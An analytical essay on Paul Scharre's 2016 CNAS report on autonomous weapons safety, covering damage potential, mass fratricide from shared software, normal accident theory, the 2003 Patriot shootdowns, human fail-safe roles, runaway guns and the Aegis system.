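# Paul Scharre's "Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk" (2016): accidents, fratricide and the idea of a "flash war"

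## The report and its central claim: damage before a human can intervene

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* is a report by Paul Scharre on the safety of autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets that no human has individually chosen. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it in February 2016. Scharre argues that such weapons will sometimes fail, as all complicated machines do, and that their failures could be far worse than those of similar weapons that wait for a person's approval, because no person is in place to stop them from repeating a wrong attack. He fears fratricide (attacks on one's own or allied forces), civilian deaths and the unintended escalation of a crisis.

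Before writing the report, Scharre served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to CNAS's biography *Paul Scharre*, he led the working group there that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's November 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive's stated purpose is to minimise the "probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that the human operators did not mean to attack. Scharre's report uses the same term and the same division of risk into probability and consequence.

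In June 2026 the Trump administration gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite its autonomous weapons policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) responded with a letter warning that a hasty revision could endanger American and allied troops. Scharre had raised much the same concern ten years earlier.

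### Scope and evidence

The report belongs to the Ethical Autonomy Project, which CNAS ran with money from the MacArthur Foundation. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) opened the series, and a paper on "meaningful human control" and a primer for United Nations delegates followed. By then, activists from 54 organisations were campaigning against "killer robots", and governments had begun to discuss the subject at the UN in May 2014. Most of that debate concerned law and morality.

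Scharre puts both aside. He assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions and that a military can use it lawfully in at least some places. He admits that this assumption is contestable, and gives the example of a weapon that attacks military vehicles, or operates undersea, with no civilians present and tight limits on time and area. The assumption concedes a good deal to those who favour autonomous weapons. It also makes his argument harder to dismiss, because the argument applies even to weapons that would pass a legal review.

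Scharre had little direct evidence. Autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", he wrote in 2016, although at least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire on their own at incoming rockets and missiles under human supervision. (By December 2026 the Pentagon was setting deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.) Scharre therefore reasons largely from accidents with other machines. His civilian cases include the Three Mile Island and Fukushima nuclear accidents, Apollo 13, the two lost space shuttles, the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. His main military cases are the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the false missile alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed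 in 1983.

The report does not include two cases that readers often associate with Scharre: runaway guns (machine guns that keep firing after the trigger is released) and the US Navy's Aegis combat system. He added them in his 2018 book *Army of None*, which reuses and extends the report.

### Failure and control

Scharre defines a failure as any case in which an autonomous system stops behaving as its operator intended. Broken parts, software bugs, hacking, an unfamiliar environment or an operator's mistake can cause one. The probability of failure is the likelihood of such behaviour in a particular environment, and the consequence is the damage the system could do there until someone corrects it or it stops.

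Operators therefore have two ways to stay in control. They can predict where the system will fail and keep it away from those conditions, or they can step in once it has failed. Reporting on the study for the *New York Times*, Markoff (2016), in *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that such weapons "could be uncontrollable in real-world environments". Scharre's claim about prediction is narrower than that. A complex system may behave predictably and safely almost all the time, he says; the trouble is that nobody can check its behaviour under every possible condition, so operators don't know exactly where the safe conditions end. That leaves more work for the second kind of control, and there everything depends on how the human and the machine share the task:

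- A semi-autonomous weapon (human in the loop) engages only targets that a human has chosen or approved.
- A supervised autonomous weapon (human on the loop) engages on its own while a human watches and can stop it.
- A fully autonomous weapon (human out of the loop) is one that no human can supervise or stop in time while it is operating.

None of this depends on how intelligent the machine is. A household thermostat is fully autonomous when its owner is out, but supervised if the owner can watch and adjust it from a phone. Usage still varies. Scharre and Horowitz complained in 2015 that "autonomous weapon" had no internationally agreed definition, and Tan (2026) described much the same confusion in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

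A type of human control can also be weaker in practice than on paper. Scharre's example is a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake. These are a real safeguard if the car is moving slowly and the driver is paying attention, but at highway speed in dense traffic, with a distracted driver, they are "merely the illusion of control". Approving targets one at a time has the same weakness if the operator lacks the information to judge them.

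### Damage potential

Scharre's central concept is damage potential: the harm a failing system could do before it stops or a human can correct it. This depends first on the inherent hazard of the task. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks or radars. Damage potential also depends on the delay before correction, which includes the time an operator needs to notice a problem and work out what to do, plus any lag in communications. The remaining factors for a single weapon are how fast it engages targets, how much ammunition it carries (its magazine depth) and how far it can reach. Scharre contrasts an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of ordnance, which could wreck a city district, with a small quadcopter carrying a pistol, which could not, though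 both could be fully autonomous.

Scharre gives no formula, but a small calculation with invented figures, which are not his, shows how the factors interact. Suppose a weapon fires every 30 seconds, carries 8 rounds and misreads every target from the moment a fault sets in. If the operator needs two minutes to stop it, it makes 4 wrong engagements, at 0, 30, 60 and 90 seconds. If nobody can stop it, it makes 8. In general the number of wrong engagements is roughly

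*N* = min(*M*, *T*/*s*),

where *M* is the number of rounds, *T* the delay before correction and *s* the interval between shots.

If the same weapon fires every 10 seconds, it is empty after 70 seconds, and an operator who needs two minutes to intervene can't prevent any of the shots. The weapon still has a human on the loop, but it does as much damage as a fully autonomous one. A semi-autonomous version would probably make one wrong engagement, provided that the operator sees the result of the first shot and refuses to approve a second.

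These figures are upper limits. A weapon can attack eight wrong targets only if eight things it might mistake for targets are within its reach, and in an empty stretch of ocean there may be none.

### Four weapons with the same fault

To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars. He supposes that all four use the same sensor and targeting algorithm, and that the algorithm has begun to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

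The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes and has a narrow field of view. It is useful only if the crew fires it at a known or likely radar. A fault would matter only if a wrong object were within that narrow view during the short time the seeker is active. If one missile goes astray, the crew can choose not to fire another.

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack and dives into it. It can stay up for more than two and a half hours, and its operators need only a rough idea of where enemy radars might be. Like the HARM, it destroys itself in the attack, so it can hit at most one wrong target. But it can search a much larger area for much longer than the HARM, which gives it more chances to find a wrong target, and its operators may have no way to call it back.

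The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that launch missiles and return to base. The semi-autonomous drone searches a wide area, radios each target it finds to a human controller and waits for approval. The fully autonomous drone strikes whatever its algorithm identifies as a radar, without human approval. It might stay aloft for 8 to 24 hours and roam thousands of miles. No country had said it meant to build such a drone.

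| Weapon | Who picks the target | Time aloft | Most wrong engagements before an operator can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | The crew | About 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Harpy | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A controller approves each one | Not specified | 1 |
| Fully autonomous drone | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | Every missile on board |

The comparison works best for the two drones, which differ mainly in whether a person approves each strike and have very different worst cases. It works less well for the HARM and the Harpy. Each has a single warhead, so one faulty Harpy can destroy no more than one faulty HARM. The Harpy's two and a half hours of searching raise the chance that it comes across a wrong target. By Scharre's own division of risk that belongs under probability, although he counts it towards damage potential. His point does hold when more than one weapon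 is in the air. If a unit launches ten Harpies and the first hits a friendly radar, the other nine may go on searching for hours, whereas a unit that fires HARMs one at a time can stop after the first mistake.

The launch decision also differs. A HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar stands in the middle of a town, while a Harpy crew can only judge whether radars in the area are, in general, worth attacking. Because a drone can return, a commander might send one on patrol before any fighting has begun, which raises the danger of escalation.

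### Mass fratricide

Militaries buy weapons in large numbers and install the same software in all of them, so a flaw in one copy is present in every other, and a hacker who finds a way into one has probably found a way into the rest. Scharre therefore asks militaries to add up the damage potential of all the identical weapons in use at once. If nobody could stop them, fifty copies of the invented weapon above could make 400 wrong engagements.

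Scharre illustrates a shared flaw with an incident involving eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, which he takes from a retired Air Force general's remarks on CNN. When the aircraft crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the planes. Everyone knew where the date line was, but testing had missed what the software would do there. The fighters attacked nobody, so the case is evidence that systems can fail simultaneously, but not of how often such failures would turn weapons on friendly troops.

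Scharre writes that one soldier's error can kill many people, but that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same error in the same way. He sees mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side, as a risk that autonomous weapons introduce.

How much does this prove? Take fifty weapons, each with a 2% chance of failing during a campaign (again, the figures are invented). The expected number of failures is 50 × 0.02, which is one. That holds whether the faults are independent or shared, but the possible outcomes look quite different:

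- With independent faults there is about a 64% chance that at least one weapon fails and about a 0.3% chance that five or more do. The chance that all fifty fail is around one in 10^85, which is to say nil.
- With one fault common to all of them, there is a 98% chance that none fails and a 2% chance that all fifty do.

Shared software doesn't raise the average number of failures, and in 98 campaigns out of 100 it gives the better result. The conclusion that it is more dangerous depends on a further assumption that fifty failures at once are worse than fifty spread over many campaigns. This is often plausible in war, because an army can absorb the loss of an aircraft now and then, while fifty losses in an afternoon might decide a battle. But the assumption will be truer of some weapons than of others.

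Real fleets also fall somewhere between these two extremes. Weapons with a shared flaw fail together only if they meet the same trigger. The F-22s were flying together, but fifty weapons scattered across a front might not all meet the fatal condition on the same day. An enemy who has discovered the trigger can supply it everywhere, so a deliberate attack makes it more likely that the whole fleet will fail together. Human errors are also less independent than Scharre suggests, because soldiers share training, doctrine and sometimes faulty intelligence. The Patriot crews of 2003, for example, shared a habit of trusting their system too much.

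Semi-autonomous weapons also run on common software. If fifty of them develop the same fault, they will present fifty wrong targets for approval. Friendly forces are protected because a person must approve each target, and after the first bad strike everyone else can be warned to stop approving them.

### The objection that people err too

Keeping human operators in charge could lead to more deaths if they make more mistakes than machines would. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *IEEE Spectrum* in August 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties in war and that a ban was premature. Scharre cites the article and accepts its premise that people kill friendly troops and civilians by mistake and sometimes commit atrocities on purpose.

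Lewis (2018) argued similarly in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study for the research organisation CNA. American and other soldiers had accidentally killed civilians in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen, so Lewis saw little sense in demanding perfection of a machine. Lewis thought a better test was whether the machine poses less risk to civilians than a human soldier would in the same setting. Lewis also rated the real risk behind common concerns about military AI as low.

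That rating does not rebut Scharre, because Lewis was referring to the concerns that AI would destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody would be accountable for them and that they can't tell soldiers from civilians. Lewis took seriously Scharre's concern about a malfunctioning weapon that nobody can stop. The same study counts fratricide and attacks on civilians among the "serious and immediate risks", and lists the lack of a human operator to override problems as something that testing must address.

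Lewis does disagree with Scharre about where control lies. He points to the planning, rules of engagement and training through which militaries control force long before anyone pulls a trigger. In Afghanistan, coalition forces reduced the civilian deaths they caused partly by making some decisions earlier, so that soldiers had fewer to make under pressure. Planners could treat autonomous weapons the same way. A weapon confined to a small, empty area for twenty minutes can do less damage, even if nobody is watching it. Scharre accepts this for very simple weapons but doubts that it will work for complex ones, because it relies on operators knowing in advance how the weapon will behave.

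Scharre answers the argument from error rates by saying that the size of the worst failure also matters. Even if an autonomous weapon fails less often than a human-controlled one, a whole fleet failing together could be catastrophic. Suppose fifty human-controlled weapons each have an independent 4% chance of a bad failure, while fifty autonomous weapons share a single 2% chance, so all fifty fail together or none do. The human-controlled weapons fail twice as often on average, so a commander who wants the fewest deaths over many campaigns should choose the autonomous ones. Human-controlled weapons are the better choice for a commander who could not survive losing all fifty at once.

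So the reply shows that a lower error rate doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons are too dangerous to use. If the shared chance of failure were one in a million instead of one in fifty, most commanders would probably accept it. Scharre doesn't call for a ban, but says that the military need for autonomous weapons "must be quite high" to justify the risk. He bases this on a further claim, which damage potential alone cannot support, that some failures are inevitable over a long enough period of use, however good the engineering.

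## Why accidents are expected: normal accident theory and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Scharre takes the idea that some failures are inevitable from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who set it out in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). By a "normal" accident Perrow means one that is rare but to be expected, because it follows from the way a system is built. The argument goes like this:

1. In a complex system, parts that seem to have nothing to do with one another can interact, and there are too many combinations for anyone to list or test in advance.
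2. If the system is also tightly coupled, a fault in one part spreads to others too fast for people to step in.
3. So small faults will sometimes combine into a serious accident before anyone can stop them, and over enough use at least one such accident is to be expected.

On this view, better management can help only to a limited extent, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite remedies. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) that tight coupling requires central authority, since a small mishap can grow quickly, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment.

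Perrow's best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure-relief valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

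### The Patriot in Iraq

Scharre uses the Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, to show that weapons can fail in the same way. An operator must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates much lower, where its radar picks up far more objects that it could mistake for a missile.

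During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot crews' job was to stop ballistic missiles, though they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They had no general air-defence role, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably destroyed every one, but they also shot down two allied aircraft.

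The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Scharre dates its loss to 24 March, but the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) puts it at 02:48 local time on 23 March. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, and its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

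The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a query that friendly aircraft answer automatically in code. It got no answer because the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, which the airmen didn't know about. The battery couldn't use a second, unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used, because it didn't have the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider airspace either. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

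Scharre describes this as the failure of three independent systems, namely the automated classification, the IFF and the human in the loop. The Ministry of Defence's account suggests that they were not independent. The Patriot's computer treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the fault in the Tornado helped cause the misclassification, and the crew then relied on both the IFF and the classification. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together one time in a million, but if a failure of the first always makes the other two fail, all three will fail together one time in a hundred. The case therefore illustrates tight coupling better than his description does.

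On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it, destroying the radar but killing nobody. The battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode, according to a *Washington Post* story cited by UPI (2003). If that is right, the Patriot had no human on the loop at the time.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby so they could take a second look before the system fired. A British officer assured his crews that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". Then, on 2 April, the Patriot's computer reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, and the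 first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks that the interceptor's own seeker, finding no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who had named the Patriots as one of his main worries in his last email home.

The standby order failed as a safeguard because, with the battery in automatic mode and its launchers on standby, an order to prepare to fire was also an order to fire. Each setting made sense by itself, but together they produced the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. The standby order didn't cause the accident, since a battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready would presumably have fired at the false track anyway.

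Accounts of the false track differ. In 2017 Hawley attributed it to electromagnetic interference, but in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) he wrote that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Ding's explanation may reconcile the two. He writes that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the "ghost track" of a missile. If so, the F/A-18 may have helped to create the false track, and its presence nearby was less of a coincidence.

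### Two shootdowns out of how many?

Sources give two failure rates for the Patriot. Scharre follows the Army in counting 2 fratricides in 11 engagements, or 18%, a rate the Army called unacceptable. His later book *Army of None* gives 3 in 12, or 25%, as does Ding. The higher count includes the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft fired and the Patriot did not, so 2 in 11 is the better figure for how often the Patriot shot at the wrong target.

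Neither figure measures how likely a Patriot was to fire at a passing friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, and Patriots shot down two of them, or about one in 20,500. Mistakes were still a high share of engagements because Iraq fired so few missiles. If the Patriots had engaged 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2% of engagements. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1, and noted that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks.

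The board also counted 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had observed every flight, there would have been 60 × 41,000 = 2.46 million encounters, which is presumably why it wrote of "millions" of possible observations. With that many chances, even a very small risk adds up. If *p* is the chance of a wrong shot in one encounter and *n* the number of encounters, the expected number of wrong shots is *np*. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one is

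1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*).

Scharre's example is a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide. An official who heard that it was 99.99% safe might reasonably approve it. Over a million encounters it would commit about 100 fratricides. For two million encounters, roughly the scale of the 2003 war, the figures are:

| Chance of a wrong shot per encounter | Expected wrong shots | Chance of at least one |
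|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02 | 2% |

With two shootdowns, the real Patriot's failure rate works out to about one in a million. This is a hundred times lower than the rate for the weapon in Scharre's example, but still too high to make a war without fratricide likely.

These figures are rough. Most flights never came near most batteries, so there were fewer encounters than assumed and the risk in each was correspondingly higher. The encounters also weren't independent, because an aircraft with a dead transponder won't answer any battery it passes. If encounters came in groups of 100 that all went right or all went wrong, then at a risk of one in a million, the chance of any accident would drop from 86% to about 2%, but the accident would consist of 100 wrong shots.

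Testing can prove little about failures this rare. To be 95% confident that wrong shots are rarer than one in a million, testers would need about three million encounters without a failure. They could run that many only in simulation, and a simulation contains only the conditions its programmers thought to include. People are also poor at guessing such rates. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that estimates of the space shuttle's chance of failure ranged from about 1 in 100 among NASA's working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among its managers.

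### Normal accident or neglect?

Much of what went wrong with the Patriot had already been identified, whereas Perrow's theory is about interactions that nobody could have listed in advance. UPI reported that in a 1988 exercise, Patriot batteries "fired on" half of the friendly aircraft that strayed into their zones while IFF and radio were jammed, and on 6% once IFF was working. A simulation in the 1990s suggested that crews who waited 60 seconds before firing would cut fratricide by 86% without letting any more hostile aircraft through. The Defense Science Board wrote that IFF had performed poorly in many exercises and that the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

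The misclassification was also a known risk. According to Hawley, operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes confused one kind of target with another, but the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor told its crews. Scharre acknowledges in *Army of None* that testers had identified the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, and after the war an investigator told him that his old paper had "predicted everything that happened".

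Hawley's team partly blamed automation bias, operators' uncritical trust in an automated system's output. Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that operators with this bias in effect hand control to the machine. The general who asked for the study wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

"Bias" suggests a lapse by the individual, though, which doesn't fit the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado very well. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported US Central Command's conclusion that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. Their training had not covered the threats specific to Iraq or how to recognise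 a false alarm, and they had very little information to check the computer's classification against, so it is hard to see what a less trusting crew would have based a different decision on. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the Patriot would have reclassified it as its flight path changed, but if it had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed the Patriot crew.

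The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004). Scharre treats this kind of combination of factors as a mark of a normal accident. But Caplin added that the same is true of most aircraft accidents, so having several causes does little to distinguish normal accidents from others.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory better, because it took a false track, an unusual combination of settings and a misunderstood order. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military investigation traced it to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch, but Hawley considered this hindsight bias. But there may have been warnings. A news story in the AI Incident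 Database quotes a witness who saw Patriot operators staring at their screens, unsure whether the missiles on them were real, until a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. If crews were seeing phantom missiles before 2 April, somebody could have foreseen that a crew would fire at one.

Hawley still calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents. He argues that the automation is too brittle to run without human help, while people are poor at monitoring it and stepping in when it goes wrong, so some failures are bound to happen. This seems about right for the F/A-18 shootdown but too generous to the Army in the case of the Tornado, since the Army knew of the faults that mattered most and had years to fix them.

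Ding argues that the trouble starts earlier, when a military buys its software. The Pentagon has usually followed a "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and write the program, and soldiers first try it near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding says this produces software with confusing controls, weaknesses that nobody discovers because the programmers don't know how soldiers will use it, and known faults that stay in because it is too late to remove them. Raytheon used this method on the Patriot, whose software it had been modernising under a contract from 1985.

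His clearest example comes from the Gulf War. A Patriot failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The system's tracking grew less accurate the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about this and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to go so long without a restart. Since the flaw was already known, the failure can be explained without a theory of unforeseeable interactions.

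Ding grants that the F/A-18 case fits Perrow's normal accident theory best, because ghost tracks would have been hard to discover during development. He also accepts that bad development can make a weapon complex and tightly coupled, so both explanations can be true of the same accident. His evidence that a better process prevents accidents is thin. Three of his four cases are accidents, and the only success is a scheduling tool used over 17 days in the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. He does not compare these cases with waterfall-built weapons that never had an accident.

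Suppose he is right anyway, and better development would make wrong shots ten times rarer than the Patriot's one in a million. The chance of at least one wrong shot in a war like that of 2003 would fall from 86% to 18%. With a hundredfold improvement, it would be 2%. A commander would care a good deal about these differences, even though Scharre could still say that an accident was bound to happen eventually.

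Calling accidents "inevitable" obscures that difference. Any event with a fixed chance above zero becomes almost certain over enough trials, so even a toaster will fail "over a long enough time horizon". The claim is also very hard to refute, because if a weapon runs for 20 years without an accident, a defender of the theory can reply that 20 years was not long enough. At one wrong shot per billion encounters, the expected number of wrong shots would reach one only after 500 wars on the scale of 2003. Scharre's claim is useful only with a rate and a period attached, and by his own account nobody can reliably work out the rate beforehand.

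A fairer test is whether the errors persist after people have tried to fix them. Scharre writes in a footnote that the Army has since corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley, writing a year later, was less sure. The Army had added a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents the Patriot from firing without an operator's consent, and had begun to teach crews to question the computer. But similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when crews met situations they had not trained for. This modestly supports Scharre's argument and suggests a more defensible version of it, in which accidents are to be expected partly because armies leave known faults in place, and the same procurement offices would supply autonomous weapons.

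### The people who stopped the firing

Humans were involved in both shootdowns, which complicates the argument for keeping humans in the loop. The crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the target and did so by mistake. In the F/A-18 case, the order to ready the launchers caused the battery to fire, although nobody had approved that target. Scharre writes that humans were in the loop both times, but by his own definitions the second battery was a supervised autonomous weapon.

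Scharre replies that people failed to prevent the errors but did stop them from repeating. He asks the reader to imagine a Patriot that nobody could watch or halt. The F/A-18 accident was so unusual that it would probably not have happened again, but any friendly aircraft with a dead transponder and the wrong angle of descent might have been shot down as the Tornado was. Such a Patriot could have done far more damage.

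The events of 2003 only partly support this. The people who intervened were mainly commanders rather than the operators at the consoles, and their first precaution did not prevent a second loss ten days later. Commanders can also ground fully autonomous weapons once they learn of a mistake, but they can't stop the ones already in action. After 2 April the Air Force effectively took the Patriots out of the fight by removing their authority to fire, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, they launched nothing more during the war and, by luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

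## The human as a safeguard: runaway guns, Aegis and their lessons

If some failures are bound to happen, somebody has to be able to stop them, and Scharre wants that to be a person. He doesn't propose that people do the machine's work. He calls humans versus machines "a false choice" and separates three roles that an operator can have:

- An essential operator does something without which the weapon can't hit its target.
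- A moral agent judges whether the attack is justified, for example whether destroying the target is worth the harm to civilians.
- A fail-safe stops the weapon if it goes wrong or if circumstances change.

On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, the crew of an American F-15E filled all three roles at once. They were steering a bomb towards a Serbian radar using the infrared camera in the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A satellite-guided bomb would not have needed steering, but the crew could still have called off the attack if they could see the target and signal to the bomb.

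Scharre expects machines to take over the essential operator's role in many weapons, and often to perform it better than people do, but he thinks the other two roles are much harder to automate. His model is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds fired at military bases. Its radars find and track the incoming rounds, and its computer marks off a "Do Not Engage Sector" around every friendly aircraft. The system does the aiming. The operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the shot.

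Scharre concedes that if operators trusted the computer as the Patriot crews did in 2003, the human would be in the loop "in name only".

### When the link fails

A fail-safe also needs a working connection to the weapon. Today's supervised autonomous weapons are on ships, bases and vehicles with people aboard, who are wired to the weapon and can disable it by hand. An uncrewed aircraft over enemy territory depends on a radio link that the enemy will try to jam. Scharre describes three rules that a military could give it for the time when it is out of contact:

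| Rule | What it may attack | How it may defend itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets a human has already approved | Jamming and other non-lethal means |
| Fail-dangerous | Only targets a human has already approved | Limited lethal force |
| Fail-deadly | Any target it finds that fits its criteria | Lethal force |

The Pentagon's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to follow the fail-safe rule when choosing targets. Scharre thought a fail-dangerous rule might be warranted, but doubted that militaries would often need a fail-deadly one. Jam-resistant radios work over short distances, so people in crewed vehicles nearby could keep approving targets. He also rejected cutting the communications link to keep hackers out, because malware could still get in during maintenance and the owner would have given up the means of regaining control.

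The fail-dangerous rule is riskier than it looks because a drone allowed to defend itself could make the same mistake as the Patriot crew, who shot down the Tornado believing they were defending themselves, and nobody would be able to correct it.

### Centaur chess

Scharre's evidence that people and machines do better together comes from chess. In 1997 the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he founded "advanced" or "centaur" chess, in which a human and one or more chess programs play as a team. Scharre wrote in 2016 that such teams were the best players in the world.

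Scharre weakens the chess example in a footnote, where he writes that the human adds nothing and may introduce errors when a player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move. He expects the same to become true of slower games as computers improve. His source is a 2013 blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, whose title included the warning that a turning point "may be approaching". Chess programs have become much stronger since then, so the success of centaurs in 2013 is no evidence that a human still improves the play of the best programs.

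Chess is a poor test of a fail-safe, because a fail-safe is valuable in situations that the programmers did not foresee, and chess has hardly any. The program has complete information about the board, can't confuse its own pieces with the opponent's, and plays by rules that never change during a game. A person who helps the program find better moves is also acting as an essential operator, which is the role Scharre expects people to lose. The footnote's point about time does apply to weapons, and Scharre compares fast chess to defending against a salvo of missiles.

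### Runaway guns

In *Army of None*, Scharre compares a failing autonomous weapon to a machine gun that won't stop firing. While the gunner holds the trigger, the gun fires, reloads and fires again. When the gunner lets go, a small metal part called the sear stops the operating rod, which ends the cycle. If the sear is too worn to stop the rod, the gun keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition or somebody breaks the ammunition belt.

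A runaway gun at Scharre's own outpost in northeastern Afghanistan, during his military service, had a different cause. A soldier started to take apart an M249 light machine gun without unloading it. The sear came out with the pistol grip, the bolt slammed forward and fired a round, and the recoil reloaded the gun. It kept firing, leaving a line of holes across the outpost's far wall, until someone broke the ammunition belt. Nobody died. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun fired out of control on a firing range and killed nine soldiers at a neighbouring gun. Citing people who knew the weapon, Scharre writes that the cause was probably mechanical and that the gun swung towards the soldiers by bad luck, although some news reports blamed a rampaging robot.

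A runaway gun resembles a malfunctioning autonomous weapon in that one fault can produce many shots. But the machine gunner is beside the gun, knows something is wrong as soon as it keeps firing after he releases the trigger, and can break the ammunition belt. A runaway gun is therefore more like a supervised weapon that a human can stop after a short delay than a fully autonomous one. No one is close enough to a fully autonomous weapon to stop it by hand, and even someone watching from a distance might mistake its wrong shots for correct ones.

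The analogy with a runaway gun is imperfect because an autonomous weapon would aim every shot. A runaway gun fires wherever it happens to point, and most of its bullets hit nothing, so Scharre considers an autonomous weapon far more dangerous. However, an autonomous weapon might never fire in an empty desert, where it would have nothing to mistake for a target, while a runaway gun would still fire until it ran out of ammunition.

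### Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis combat system, which connects a warship's radar to its missiles, is the best evidence in the book that people can use dangerous automation safely. It has four settings:

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects on radar | Carries out the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Decides whether to fire |
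| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Must still act before it fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet its criteria | Can stop it |

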